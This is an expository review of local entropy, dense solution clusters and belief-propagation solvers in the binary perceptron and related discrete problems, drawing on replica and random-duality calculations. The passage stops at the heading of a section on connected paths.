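# Local entropy, flat minima and belief-propagation search in discrete problems

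## Background on the binary perceptron and belief propagation

Local entropy is the logarithm of the number of solutions to a discrete problem that lie close to a given setting of its variables. Statistical physicists use it to study learning and constraint problems that simple algorithms solve at large sizes even though almost every solution is far from any other. They propose that the algorithms succeed because they end up in rare regions where many solutions lie close together. These regions are a discrete version of what neural-network researchers call flat minima. Most of the theory concerns a small model called the binary perceptron, and many of the methods build on the belief propagation algorithm.

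### A hard problem that simple algorithms solve

A perceptron is a single threshold unit that computes a weighted sum of N inputs and outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. In the binary perceptron, every weight is either +1 or −1. A pattern consists of N inputs and a label, each +1 or −1, and the learning task is to find one setting of the weights that classifies αN patterns correctly. In the standard version, all inputs and labels are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, so there is no rule to discover and the task is purely to store the patterns.

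A given setting of the weights classifies a random pattern correctly with probability 1/2, so the expected number of settings that get all αN patterns right is 2^N × 2^(−αN). This drops below one when α passes 1, so 1 is an upper limit on the number of patterns per weight. The true limit, called the capacity, is about 0.833. Between 0.833 and 1, a typical pattern set has no solutions, but a few unusual sets have so many that the expected number stays high. Krauth and Mézard calculated the capacity in 1989 with methods from statistical physics. Ding and Sun's *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (2018) and Huang's *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (2024) established matching lower and upper bounds, each dependent on a numerical condition. Shmalo's *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (2026) gave a computer-assisted proof of both conditions.

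With real-valued weights, the capacity is 2, according to the review *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data* (2013). Learning is easy in this case because the classical perceptron rule, which adds misclassified patterns to the weights one at a time, always finds a solution if one exists. When the weights can take only two values, this guarantee disappears and the problem becomes NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in N.

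NP-completeness concerns the worst instances, so random patterns might have been much easier to learn, but for a long time they did not seem to be. As late as 2006, Braunstein and Zecchina wrote in *Learning by message-passing in networks of discrete synapses* that no previous practical algorithm stored more than a logarithmic number of patterns without an exponential running time. Their own algorithm, a modified belief propagation, stored a number proportional to N in networks of up to a million weights.

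By 2015 there were four such heuristics. *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) lists their algorithmic capacities, the densities up to which each one finds solutions. These are about 0.74 for reinforced belief propagation, 0.75 for a close relative called reinforced Max-Sum, and 0.69 for two much simpler rules, SBPI and CP+R. All four typically run in time almost linear in the input size. The input consists of αN patterns of N numbers each, so they take a little more than N² steps, while an exhaustive search would have to check 2^N settings.

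SBPI ("stochastic belief-propagation-inspired") is a simple algorithm. *Efficient supervised learning in networks with binary synapses* (Baldassi, Braunstein and colleagues, 2007) describes a version in which each weight is the sign of a hidden odd integer. The algorithm processes one pattern at a time. If the output is wrong, it moves every hidden integer by 2 in the direction that would help correct the error. If the output is right but flipping a single weight could make it wrong, the algorithm sometimes pushes the integers behind the weights that support the correct output further from zero, which makes those weights harder to flip later. Otherwise it does nothing. A variant that always applies the rule for barely correct outputs learned 38,400 patterns with 128,001 weights after about 35 presentations of each pattern. Without that rule, the running time grew exponentially with the number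 of weights, N, at every density tested.

Huang and Kabashima (2014) calculated, in *Origin of the computational hardness for learning with binary synapses*, that typical solutions are isolated at every density, which is hard to reconcile with these successes. A search that flips a few weights at a time should be unable to find an isolated solution, yet a rule about as simple as SBPI gets within 20 per cent of the capacity.

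### Configurations, energy and entropy

A *configuration* is one complete setting of the weights, and its *energy* is the number of patterns it misclassifies. A *solution* is a configuration with energy zero. The *Hamming distance* between two configurations is the number of weights in which they differ. For large N it is convenient to divide this distance by N, which puts two randomly chosen configurations about 0.5 apart. The *entropy* is the natural logarithm of the number of solutions, divided by N, so an entropy of s means roughly e^(sN) solutions. The *constraint density* α is the number of patterns divided by the number of weights. Multiplying all the inputs of each pattern by its label turns every required output into +1 without changing which configurations are solutions. A solution is then a configuration that makes every weighted sum positive.

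For example, a perceptron with three binary weights has eight configurations. The pattern (+,+,+) requires w₁ + w₂ + w₃ > 0, which holds for the four configurations with at least two positive weights: +++, ++−, +−+ and −++. Adding the pattern (+,−,+), which requires w₁ − w₂ + w₃ > 0, leaves two solutions, +++ and +−+, which differ only in w₂.

If the second pattern is instead (+,−,−), the condition w₁ − w₂ − w₃ > 0 again leaves two solutions, ++− and +−+. They differ in two weights, and flipping any single weight of either one produces an error. Both problems have a constraint density of 2/3 and an entropy of (ln 2)/3, about 0.23, but the solutions are neighbours only in the first, so entropy does not distinguish the two cases. Counting the solutions at distance 1 from a given solution does, and local entropy is the same kind of count for large N.

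Other energy functions have the same solutions. Counting errors gives a local search little guidance, because a pattern that is wrong by a wide margin adds as much energy as one that is nearly right. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Learning Neural Networks* (Baldassi, Borgs and colleagues, 2016) therefore defines the energy of each misclassified pattern as the smallest number of weights that must flip to correct it. For example, a pattern whose weighted sum is −5 but should be positive has energy 3, since each flip changes the sum by 2.

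### Random K-SAT and the committee machine

Two other models test whether findings about the binary perceptron hold for other problems. Random K-SAT has N true-or-false variables and αN clauses. Each clause contains K variables chosen at random, each negated with probability 1/2, and is satisfied if at least one of its K entries is true. The energy is the number of violated clauses. The main structural difference from the perceptron is that a clause involves K variables, while a pattern involves all N. A clause also excludes only one of the 2^K settings of its variables, whereas a pattern excludes half of all configurations, so the constraint densities of interest are much higher in K-SAT.

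*Local entropy as a measure for sampling solutions in Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) gives three thresholds for K = 4. Below a density of 9.38, most solutions belong to one connected cluster. Above it, they split into exponentially many clusters, each containing exponentially many solutions. From 9.547 a much smaller number of clusters dominates, and above 9.931 there are typically no solutions. A cluster is "frozen" if a finite fraction of the variables have the same value in all its solutions, and efficient algorithms seem to exist only where some clusters are unfrozen. A typical solution of the binary perceptron is the extreme case, because it forms a cluster by itself and all its variables are therefore frozen.

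The committee machine, the smallest step from the perceptron towards a real neural network, consists of several binary perceptrons whose outputs are combined by majority vote. In the tree-like version, each unit receives a separate share of the inputs, while in the fully connected version every unit receives all of them. Baldassi and Braunstein (2015) note in *A Max-Sum algorithm for training discrete neural networks* that tree-like machines are generally less powerful but easier to train. Fully connected machines also have a permutation symmetry, because exchanging the weights of two units leaves the output unchanged, so every solution has permuted copies.

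### How belief propagation works

Belief propagation (BP) uses repeated local calculations to estimate, for each weight, the fraction of all solutions in which it equals +1. Exact counting would again take about 2^N steps.

BP runs on a factor graph, a diagram with one node for each variable, one node for each constraint, and an edge wherever a constraint involves a variable. In K-SAT, each constraint node has K edges. In the perceptron, each pattern is a constraint node connected to every weight. For each weight, BP works with the *magnetisation*, the probability of +1 minus the probability of −1. It ranges from −1 to +1, and zero means that both values are equally common among the solutions.

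Each edge carries two messages, one in each direction, and both are magnetisations in an altered problem. The message m(i→μ), from weight i to pattern μ, is the magnetisation that weight i would have if pattern μ were absent. The message u(μ→i), from pattern μ to weight i, is the magnetisation that weight i would have if μ were the only pattern acting on it, with the other weights distributed as their own messages to μ indicate. The update for the messages that leave a weight is

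m(i→μ) = tanh [ Σ atanh u(ν→i) ], summing over all patterns ν other than μ.

The formula is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. If the patterns act on weight i independently, the odds of +1 against −1 are the product of the odds (1+u)/(1−u) that each pattern contributes. Since atanh u is half the logarithm of those odds, the product becomes a sum, and tanh converts the total back into a magnetisation. The sum leaves out pattern μ because its own influence would otherwise be returned to it as new evidence.

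For the opposite direction, let P₊ be the probability that the weighted sum of pattern μ is positive when weight i is +1 and the other weights take random values, independently of each other, with magnetisations m(j→μ). Let P₋ be the same probability when weight i is −1. Then

u(μ→i) = (P₊ − P₋) / (P₊ + P₋).

Computing P₊ and P₋ exactly requires a sum over all settings of the other N−1 weights. For large N, the central limit theorem implies that the contribution of these weights is close to a Gaussian with mean a = Σ ξⱼ m(j→μ) and variance b² = Σ (1 − m(j→μ)²), where ξⱼ is input j of the pattern. This approximation gives P₊ = Φ((a + ξᵢ)/b) and P₋ = Φ((a − ξᵢ)/b), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. BP starts from arbitrary messages, applies the two updates in turn until the messages stop changing, and then computes the magnetisation of each weight from the messages of all its patterns.

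In the three-weight problem with patterns (+,+,+) and (+,−,−), all messages from weights start at zero. Three of the four settings of the other two weights satisfy the first pattern if w₁ is +1, but only one does if w₁ is −1. The message to w₁ is therefore (3/4 − 1/4)/(3/4 + 1/4) = 1/2, and the second pattern contributes another 1/2. The combined estimate for w₁ is tanh(2 atanh ½) = 0.8. The two patterns' messages to w₂ cancel, as do those to w₃, so both estimates are zero. Further rounds raise the estimate for w₁ to 0.96 and then 0.98, approaching the correct value of 1, while the other two stay at zero.

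Belief propagation (BP) assumes that once pattern μ is removed, the weights that feed into it are uncorrelated, so their joint probability is a product. This is exactly true on a graph without loops. The perceptron's factor graph has many loops because every weight is connected to every pattern, but each weight contributes only a small part of each weighted sum, so the correlations that run through any one pattern are weak and fade as N grows. Baldassi and Braunstein expect BP to be exact in this limit for a single layer below capacity. Braunstein and Zecchina found numerical support for this when they used the messages to estimate the entropy of individual problems with 3,465 weights. Their estimates followed the theoretical curve, which falls steadily and reaches zero near 0.833 patterns per weight.

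The assumption is less safe in the other two models. In a fully connected committee machine, the permuted copies of each solution create strong correlations between units. In random K-SAT, correlations between distant variables persist once the solutions split into many clusters, and the messages may then never converge.

### Why the output of belief propagation is not a solution

Even exact magnetisations do not by themselves give a solution. In the example, the two solutions are ++− and +−+, so the correct magnetisations are 1, 0 and 0. These values fix w₁ at +1, but because they describe each weight separately, they do not show that w₂ and w₃ must differ. Setting w₂ and w₃ by independent coin flips therefore gives a wrong answer half the time.

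A large perceptron below capacity has the same difficulty with exponentially many solutions, mostly far apart. The magnetisation of a weight is an average over all of them, so giving each weight its more common value mixes pieces of different solutions, and the mixture generally violates some patterns. Loops in the graph are not the cause. Baldassi and Braunstein point out, for the closely related Max-Sum algorithm, that choosing each variable's value separately can fail even on a loop-free graph when there is more than one solution. To work as a solver, BP needs a way to settle on a single solution. One option is to fix a weight, run BP again, and repeat; reinforced BP does this gradually, for all weights at once.

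### Flat minima and the two claims about them

The term "flat minimum" comes from work on networks with continuous weights. In the mid-1990s, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* that training should look for large connected regions of weight space where the error stays small and nearly constant. A sharp minimum works only if the weights are specified with high precision, while many weights in a flat minimum can be given roughly, so it takes fewer bits to describe. By the minimum description length principle, a network that takes fewer bits should overfit less. The longer *Flat Minima* (1997) adds a Bayesian reading in which flat minima are the peaks of the weight distribution that hold a lot of probability. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued only that flat minima improve performance on new data, not that they are easier to reach, and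 they built a special training method to find them.

The definition does not carry over directly to binary weights, because they cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts. The smallest step is to flip one weight, which changes every weighted sum by 2. Weighted sums are usually of order √N, so most patterns are still classified correctly after a flip. But in an ordinary solution, on the order of √N patterns have a sum of exactly 1, and any flip misclassifies about half of them. All N single flips would lead to other solutions only if every sum were at least 3.

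The discrete definition of flatness is therefore based on counting solutions rather than measuring slopes. A solution is flat if the number of other solutions at a small Hamming distance from it grows exponentially with N. The local entropy is the logarithm of that number divided by N, and it is largest when every configuration at that distance is a solution. With 1,000 binary weights, for example, at most about 10^85 solutions can differ from a given one in exactly 50 weights. A flat solution may still have many neighbours that are not solutions, and single-weight flips need not connect the solutions around it.

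In their 2015 paper on dense clusters, Baldassi and colleagues claim that simple algorithms succeed because dense regions of solutions exist and are accessible, even though solutions drawn at random are isolated. They also claim that solutions in dense regions make fewer errors on new patterns. These claims about search and generalisation often appear together, but either could hold without the other, and they need different evidence.

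Random labels are enough to study search, since the question is only whether a solver can classify the training patterns correctly. Observing that solvers end up in dense regions is not enough to show that these regions make the search succeed. A rule like SBPI moves away from barely correct outputs, so it might produce solutions with many neighbours even if its success had another cause. Stronger evidence would be that algorithms stop working at the constraint density where the dense regions break up, or that no efficient algorithm ever returns an isolated solution.

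Generalisation has no meaning when labels are random, so it is usually studied in the teacher-student setting, where a second binary perceptron, the teacher, supplies the labels. If w is the student's configuration and t the teacher's, the student misclassifies a new random pattern with probability (1/π) arccos(w·t/N). Many solutions fit the data up to a density of about 1.245, beyond which only the teacher does. Below that density, one can compare solutions that all have zero training error but differ in local entropy.

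The argument for expecting a difference is Bayesian. The best prediction for a new pattern comes from a vote among all solutions, and Baldassi and colleagues wrote in 2016 that a configuration in the middle of a dense region can stand in for the many solutions around it. The argument is incomplete because a dense region contains a vanishing share of all solutions, and nothing guarantees that a vote among them would give the same prediction as a vote among the whole set.

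## Calculations of how solutions are distributed

A binary perceptron with 1,000 weights has about 10^301 configurations, so nobody can list its solutions to see where they lie. Physicists instead calculate averages over random pattern sets in the limit of large N, where N is the number of weights. An average over all solutions misses the dense regions because they contain a vanishing fraction of the solutions. The 2015 calculation that revealed these regions differs from earlier ones mainly in how much each solution counts toward the average.

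### What the replica method computes

Let Z be the number of solutions for one set of patterns. The replica method computes the average of (ln Z)/N over random pattern sets. For large N, (ln Z)/N is nearly the same for almost every pattern set, so its average describes the typical case. Averaging Z itself would be easier, but a few unusual pattern sets would dominate the result, as they do in the simple count that gives 1 as the limit.

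The difficulty is that a logarithm is hard to average. The method gets around this with the identity

⟨ln Z⟩ = lim (⟨Zⁿ⟩ − 1)/n as n → 0,

where the angle brackets denote the average over patterns. When n is a whole number, Zⁿ is the number of ways to choose n solutions, with repeats allowed, and its average is manageable. Take n = 2. Two configurations at normalised distance d both classify a random pattern correctly with probability 1/2 − arccos(1 − 2d)/(2π). This equals 1/2 at d = 0, about 0.40 at d = 0.1 and 1/4 at d = 0.5. Raising it to the power αN, multiplying by the number of pairs at that distance and summing over d gives ⟨Z²⟩. The individual patterns have dropped out, and only the distance between the two copies remains. The copies are the "replicas". Physicists usually describe their distance by the *overlap*, 1 − 2d, which is 1 for identical configurations and 0 for unrelated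 ones.

*Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (Scardecchia, 2025) breaks the general calculation into four steps. The first is to average the product of n copies over the patterns, and the second is to rewrite the result in terms of the overlaps between copies. The third is to keep only the overlaps that contribute most, since the others contribute exponentially less when N is large. The last is to assume a simple structure for the overlaps that still makes sense when n is not a whole number, and then let n go to zero.

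The simplest structure is *replica symmetry*, in which every pair of copies has the same overlap. It fails if the solutions form groups, because two solutions in the same group are then closer than two in different groups. *One-step replica symmetry breaking* allows for this by using two overlaps, one within groups and one between them. Further steps add groups inside groups.

The method is not rigorous. Knowing a function at the whole numbers does not determine it near zero, nobody has justified in general the order in which the method takes the limits of large N and small n, and the structure of the overlaps is a guess. Physicists test the guess by checking that small departures from it do not grow, by comparing with simulations, and by looking for impossible results such as a negative entropy, which in a discrete problem would mean a number of solutions between zero and one. The method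 still has a good record. Mathematicians later confirmed its predictions for the perceptron capacity and for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, a standard model of disordered magnets.

### Solutions around a typical solution

Huang and Kabashima calculated the Franz-Parisi potential to find out whether typical solutions have neighbours. One draws a solution uniformly at random, counts the other solutions at distance d from it, takes the logarithm and divides by N. The potential is the average of this number over the choice of solution and over the patterns. The calculation needs two sets of replicas, one for the solution drawn and one for the solutions counted. Huang and Kabashima assumed replica symmetry in both.

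The resulting curve peaks at the distance where most other solutions lie, and its height there is the entropy of the whole problem. The curve falls at shorter distances and reaches zero at a distance that is still positive. No other solutions lie below this minimal distance, so a typical solution is isolated.

Their formula for the slope near d = 0 shows why this happens at every positive constraint density. Integrating it gives, to leading order,

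potential ≈ d ln(1/d) − cα√d,

where c is positive and does not depend on d. The first term comes from the number of configurations at distance d, which grows as d grows. The second is the cost of satisfying the patterns. Flipping dN weights changes each weighted sum by an amount of order √(dN), while the sums themselves are of order √N. A fraction of the patterns proportional to √d therefore has a sum small enough for the flips to reverse it, and the chance that all of these patterns survive falls exponentially with αN√d. For small d the square root is always the larger term. With α = 0.5 and c = 1, to take round numbers, the gain and the cost are 0.078 and 0.071 at d = 0.02, but 0.007 and 0.016 at d = 0.001.

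The minimal distance grows with the constraint density and is very small when the density is low. Huang and Kabashima used this to explain why local search works on small or lightly loaded problems. If the minimal distance is 0.001, it has no effect in a perceptron with 500 weights, because it amounts to half a flip. For large N, they expected every algorithm that changes a few weights at a time, including reinforced message passing, to run into growing difficulty.

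The success of the four early solvers is hard to reconcile with that last expectation. The calculation supports the conclusion that typical solutions are isolated, which is weaker than Huang and Kabashima's conclusion that the solution space consists of isolated solutions. They drew the reference solution uniformly, so a class of solutions that makes up an exponentially small fraction of the total has no effect on the average, however many neighbours its members have.

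Baldassi and colleagues checked whether the solvers' solutions belong to such a class. Using belief propagation, they estimated that a solution SBPI had found for a problem with 10,001 weights at a density of 0.4 has far more solutions around it than a typical solution does. They also used random walks to count solutions around an SBPI solution for a problem with 1,001 weights. This count was also above the typical curve, although it included only solutions that the walks could reach by single flips.

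A second test used patterns labelled by a teacher, at a density of 0.5. The replica calculation predicts that the teacher is as isolated as a typical solution, and the belief-propagation estimate around the teacher matched this prediction. The estimate was again much higher around an SBPI solution to the same kind of problem. Since the belief-propagation method matched the prediction for the teacher, an error in the method is unlikely to explain the difference.

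### Weighting solutions by their neighbours

To describe these unusual solutions, Baldassi and colleagues changed the probability of drawing each reference configuration. Let 𝒩(W,d) be the number of solutions at distance d from W. Each solution W has weight 𝒩(W,d)^y, and every other configuration has weight zero. Increasing y shifts the probability towards solutions with many others at that distance. Physicists call this a *large-deviation* measure because it can reveal solutions that ordinary sampling would almost never produce.

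A small example shows the effect. Suppose that a problem with five bits has 16 solutions: the string 00000, the five strings with a single 1, and the ten strings with three 1s. For so few bits it is simplest to score each solution by the number of solutions within distance 1, including itself. The string 00000 scores 6. A string with a single 1 scores 2, for itself and 00000. A string with three 1s scores only 1, because every flip turns it into a string with two or four 1s, which is not a solution. Raising the scores to the power y gives these shares of the total weight:

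| Solutions | Number | Score | Share at y = 0 | Share at y = 1 | Share at y = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1 | 6 | 6.25% | 23.1% | 81.2% |
| One 1 | 5 | 2 | 31.25% | 38.5% | 15.0% |
| Three 1s | 10 | 1 | 62.5% | 38.5% | 3.8% |

At y = 0 all 16 solutions count equally, so the ten isolated ones hold most of the weight. At y = 3 the solution at the centre of the small cluster holds 81% of the weight.

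Setting y = 0 gives the Franz-Parisi potential for large problems too. At y = 1, the total weight equals the number of pairs of solutions at distance d, so the measure describes typical pairs. Huang, Wong and Kabashima published essentially this calculation in 2013. As y becomes very large, only the solutions with the most neighbours contribute to the measure.

The *local entropy* S_I is now the average of ln 𝒩(W,d)/N over references drawn with the new weights. The *external entropy* S_E is the logarithm of the number of references that carry most of the weight, divided by N. The total weight is about e^(N(S_E + yS_I)), so a rare type of reference can outweigh a common one if it has enough neighbours and y is large enough.

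Suppose that a problem has e^(0.3N) solutions with a local entropy of zero and e^(0.05N) solutions with a local entropy of 0.1. With 1,000 weights, uniform sampling would find a solution of the second kind about once in e^250 attempts. But the total weight of the second kind is e^((0.05 + 0.1y)N), which exceeds e^(0.3N) once y exceeds 2.5. At that point the local entropy jumps from 0 to 0.1, and the external entropy drops from 0.3 to 0.05. A real problem would probably have a range of local entropies, so raising y would move the measure gradually towards denser and rarer references.

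The condition on distance is essential. Without it, and without the condition that the reference be a solution, the equations become the standard ones for one-step replica symmetry breaking, with y acting as a parameter that physicists already used. Those equations do not reveal the dense regions, which helps explain why researchers had not found them in decades of work on the perceptron.

### Dense cores and the change near 0.77

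With no patterns to satisfy (α = 0), the local entropy at distance d reaches its upper bound, −d ln d − (1 − d) ln(1 − d). For a typical solution, the local entropy curve starts far below this bound and is never positive near d = 0.

With the new weights, Baldassi and colleagues found a positive local entropy close to d = 0 at every density below the capacity. At the shortest distances, the curves for different densities nearly coincide with the bound and each other, which is why they called the dense regions "extremely dense at their core". The core shrinks as the density rises and vanishes at the capacity. At large distances, the curve meets the entropy of the whole problem because typical solutions make up most of the count there.

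A local entropy curve can lie close to the bound even when few of the configurations at a given distance are solutions, because local entropy measures only the exponential rate at which the number of solutions grows with the number of weights, N. If the curve is 0.001 below the bound, the fraction of configurations that are solutions is roughly e^(−0.001N), or about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 weights.

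The curve of local entropy against distance changes shape at a density of about 0.77. Below that density, local entropy increases steadily with distance until it reaches the entropy of the whole problem. At 0.78, it rises and then falls over a range of intermediate distances. At 0.79, the curve has a gap and some negative values. With a teacher, the same change happens at a density of about 1.1.

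A falling curve constrains every reference, because the calculation chooses the best reference separately for each distance. If the highest possible count at distance 0.05 is lower than some reference's count at 0.03, that reference must have fewer solutions at 0.05 than at 0.03, so its dense surroundings end in a sparser shell. Below 0.77, the calculation does not imply such a shell.

Baldassi and colleagues speculated that the change occurs because the dense cores lie inside one huge connected structure up to 0.77, after which the structure breaks and the cores become separate and hard to find. The curves alone cannot confirm or rule this out, because they give the number of solutions at a given distance but do not show whether a path of small steps through solutions leads to them. Finding that out takes a different calculation.

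The change falls fairly close to the densities at which the algorithms start to fail. The best two of the four early solvers stop finding solutions at about 0.74 and 0.75, a little below the change at 0.77. With a teacher, all four do well except at densities between roughly 1 and 1.5, so they start to struggle slightly before the change at 1.1. A match at the point of failure is the stronger kind of evidence for the claim about search, but this match rests on a few measured numbers and an approximate calculation.

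### Negative external entropy and replica symmetry breaking

At every density and distance, the replica-symmetric approximation used by Baldassi and colleagues gives a negative external entropy once y exceeds some value. This would mean that the weight is concentrated on fewer than one reference configuration. In a large random problem, such a result can describe only exceptional pattern sets, so beyond that value of y the equations no longer describe the typical set.

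As y rises, the weight moves to denser, rarer references. In an exact calculation, this would stop at the densest references that a typical pattern set contains. The replica-symmetric equations instead continue to references with more neighbours than any that exist, so the external entropy falls below zero.

To avoid this, Baldassi and colleagues kept y finite. For each density and distance, they used the largest y at which the external entropy was not negative, which is where it equals zero. The number of references is then smaller than any exponential in N but still larger than one. Because the densest references correspond to infinite y, they regarded their local entropies as probably too low. The largest permitted y grows without limit as the distance goes to zero, so this compromise affects the result about dense cores less than it affects the results at intermediate distances.

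Another contradiction appears between about 0.77 and 0.79. At the ends of the range where the curve falls, the solutions counted around a reference are as close to one another as they are to the reference, so any of them could itself serve as a reference. The local entropy is positive, so there are exponentially many of them, but the number of references is supposed to be smaller than exponential. The equations therefore cannot be right in this range. The change at 0.77 is partly a prediction about the solutions and partly the point where the approximation breaks down.

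In their second 2015 paper, on sampling solutions, Baldassi and colleagues repeated the analysis without requiring the reference to be a solution. In the five-bit example, 11000 is not a solution, but five of its neighbours are, so it scores 5. There are ten such strings, and five more with four 1s that score 4. At y = 3 these fifteen non-solutions would hold 86% of the weight and 00000 only 12%, but by y = 30, 00000 would hold 96%. Dropping the requirement therefore makes a large difference at moderate y and hardly any at very large y.

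In the large calculation too, the local entropy at infinite y is the same whether or not the reference must be a solution. The probability that a free reference misclassifies a given pattern also falls exponentially to zero as the distance shrinks, so a configuration at the centre of a small dense region is very likely to be a solution. This suggests that an algorithm can solve a problem by maximising local entropy, without directly trying to reduce the errors.

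With a free reference, replica symmetry wrongly predicts a positive local entropy even above the capacity, where there are no solutions. Baldassi and colleagues therefore moved to one-step replica symmetry breaking, in which the references fall into groups. They kept the symmetric assumption for the solutions around each reference, arguing that a dense region should have no further groups inside it.

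This removed all but one of the impossible results. The external entropy was still negative at all densities and distances, though it was much closer to zero than in the symmetric calculation at infinite y, and it approached zero as the distance did. Using a finite y might have fixed this, but those equations were too computationally demanding to solve. The main findings still held. Near d = 0 the curves approached the bound at every density below the capacity, and above a density of about 0.77 a gap appeared in which the equations had no solution.

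The two versions make different errors but agree on both the dense cores and the density at which the change occurs, so they support each other to some extent. Neither is a fully consistent solution. The existence of dense cores looks secure at this level of rigour, but the exact value of 0.77 and what happens to the solutions above it are less certain.

### A simpler explanation through margins

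A later calculation finds dense solutions by a different method and makes it easier to see why they exist. In *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks*, Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues (2023) drew the reference solution uniformly from those with a larger margin than the problem requires, which are exponentially rarer than ordinary solutions. The margin κ is the smallest weighted sum divided by √N, so in a solution with margin 0.5, every weighted sum is at least 0.5√N.

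Calculations show that a reference solution with any extra margin, however small, has exponentially many solutions around it at short distances. The reasoning that explains isolated solutions also explains this result. Flipping a fraction d of the weights changes each sum, divided by √N, by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 2√d. If the margin is 0.5 and d is 0.01, a pattern at the margin fails only if the change exceeds 2.5 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 0.6%. At d = 0.0025, the change must exceed five standard deviations, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 million. As the distance shrinks, the entropy lost by requiring the patterns to be satisfied therefore falls much faster than the d ln(1/d) term for the number of nearby configurations, so exponentially many of those configurations are solutions.

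A typical solution lacks this protection, because some of its sums lie arbitrarily close to zero on this scale. Isolated solutions therefore differ from dense ones in that they only just classify some patterns correctly. By the same argument, the dense core shrinks as the density of patterns rises, because the largest margin that any solution can have falls, reaching zero at the capacity.

Among the references that Baldassi and colleagues studied in this way, those with the largest possible margin had the highest local entropy at short distances. The density at which their local entropy stops increasing steadily with distance is called the *local entropy transition*. For the ordinary perceptron, this density is close to the value from the 2015 calculation.

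They then varied the margin that the problem requires, including negative values, which allow a sum to have the wrong sign by a small amount. For each margin they computed the transition and ran several solvers on problems with 1,000 weights. No solver got past the transition at any margin. Focusing belief propagation, which couples several copies of the problem to search for dense regions, stopped finding solutions almost exactly at the transition. A match across a range of margins is much less likely to be an accident than a match at the single value of 0.77, although 1,000 weights is a small number for a claim about the limit of large N.

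### Continuous weights and other models

The same paper gives a reason not to treat the transition as a barrier in itself. It compares binary weights with continuous ones in a perceptron whose weight vector has a fixed length. With a required margin of zero or more, the continuous model's solutions form a single connected region, so Baldassi and colleagues required a negative margin, which makes the set of solutions more complicated.

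In the continuous model, local entropy is the logarithm of a volume of solutions instead of a count, so it can be negative. Typical solutions have a positive volume of other solutions around them at every distance, so they are not isolated. As in the binary case, reference solutions with a larger margin lie in denser regions, and their local entropy curve stops increasing steadily at some number of patterns per weight. For a required margin of −0.5, this number is about 4.2.

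In the continuous model, however, stochastic gradient descent and focusing belief propagation both found solutions beyond the transition, apparently up to densities close to the capacity. Baldassi and colleagues suggest that a search can still use the remaining solutions in this model because they have neighbours, whereas those in the binary model are isolated or lie in small separate regions. If they are right, the break-up of dense regions stops a search only when it can reach no other solutions. Their estimate of the transition becomes unreliable when the required margin is very negative, because replica symmetry is then a poor approximation.

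When weights can take more than two values, solutions are distributed much as they are for binary weights. Baldassi, Gerace and colleagues (2016), in *Learning may need only few bits of synaptic precision*, let each weight take any whole-number value from 0 to L. Inputs and outputs were 0 or 1 and could be mostly 0, as in real neurons. Typical solutions were isolated for every L and every level of sparsity. Dense regions also existed, and in all the cases tested they remained accessible, by the criterion of a steadily increasing curve, up to at least 90% of capacity. The corresponding figure for the ordinary binary perceptron is about 92% (0.77/0.833).

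Extra values raise the capacity, but the gains shrink quickly. With equally frequent 0s and 1s, the capacity is 0.59 for two values and approaches 1 as L grows. The 2023 paper reports that tree-like committee machines with binary weights also have isolated typical solutions and rare dense regions.

Scardecchia applied the method to a different kind of problem, the fixed points of a random network in which every neuron is connected to every other. A fixed point is a pattern of activity that does not change when the neurons update. Each neuron is also connected to itself, and strengthening this connection has the opposite effect to raising the constraint density. Every pattern of activity is a fixed point when the connection is very strong, but when it is weak the fixed points are isolated or in extremely narrow clusters. Large dense clusters appear once the strength passes a critical value,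 and the local entropy curve changes shape at a strength between 0.07 and 0.1.

In this network, too, dense clusters could exist without a simple method finding them. Focusing belief propagation could reach them, but the network's own update rule converged only above a second, higher threshold, which depended on the number of neurons.

### Stojnic's calculation

These results all rest on replica calculations, mostly by overlapping groups of researchers, so a different method is a useful check. In *Rare dense solutions clusters in asymmetric binary perceptrons*, Stojnic (2025) computed the local entropy with random duality theory. This method rewrites a random problem as an optimisation over two sets of vectors coupled by a random matrix, then replaces the matrix with simpler random vectors. Successive refinements, called levels of lifting, make the replacement more accurate. Stojnic worked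 at the second level, with normally distributed inputs instead of ±1 inputs.

The calculation did not require the reference configuration to be a solution, and it used the limit that corresponds to infinite y. This makes a negative result especially informative, because if no configuration has exponentially many solutions at a given distance, no solution does either.

At a density of 0.77, he found a consistent local entropy at every distance he examined. At 0.78, it broke down. No coupling between the reference and the counted solutions could hold exponentially many solutions at distances below about 0.0035, except at distances too near zero for the numerical calculation to resolve. The breakdown therefore lies between 0.77 and 0.78, which agrees with the 2015 value of about 0.77.

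His figures also show how thin the dense regions have become by then. At a distance of 0.005, the local entropy is 0.0049 when the density is 0.77 and 0.0015 when it is 0.78, while the upper bound is 0.0315. In a perceptron with 10,000 weights and a density of 0.77, this corresponds to about e^49 solutions among e^315 configurations that differ from the reference in 50 weights, so the solutions are still very numerous but make up a tiny fraction of the configurations at that distance. Near the transition, the curve must follow the bound only at distances much smaller than 0.005.

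The agreement is only partly independent evidence. Stojnic notes that his equations become identical to those of the second 2015 paper when two quantities in that paper are close to zero, as they seem to be in practice. His calculation confirms that a different mathematical method gives nearly the same equations, but it uses the same approximation, stopping after a small number of refinements. He did not compute further refinements but expects them to change the numbers only slightly.

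Stojnic also compares local entropy with another predictor of where algorithms fail, the overlap gap property, which holds when pairs or larger groups of solutions never occur at certain intermediate distances from each other. Both are easier to analyse in the symmetric binary perceptron, where each weighted sum must lie between two bounds. Stojnic reports that Barbier and colleagues found that, at low constraint densities, the local entropy predictions for this model scale in nearly the same way as those of the overlap gap property. Both predictions also match the performance of a known algorithm up to a logarithmic factor. For the ordinary binary perceptron, Stojnic leaves open whether the breakdown of local entropy causes algorithms to fail near 0.77 or only accompanies the failure.

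## Calculations of connected paths between solutions

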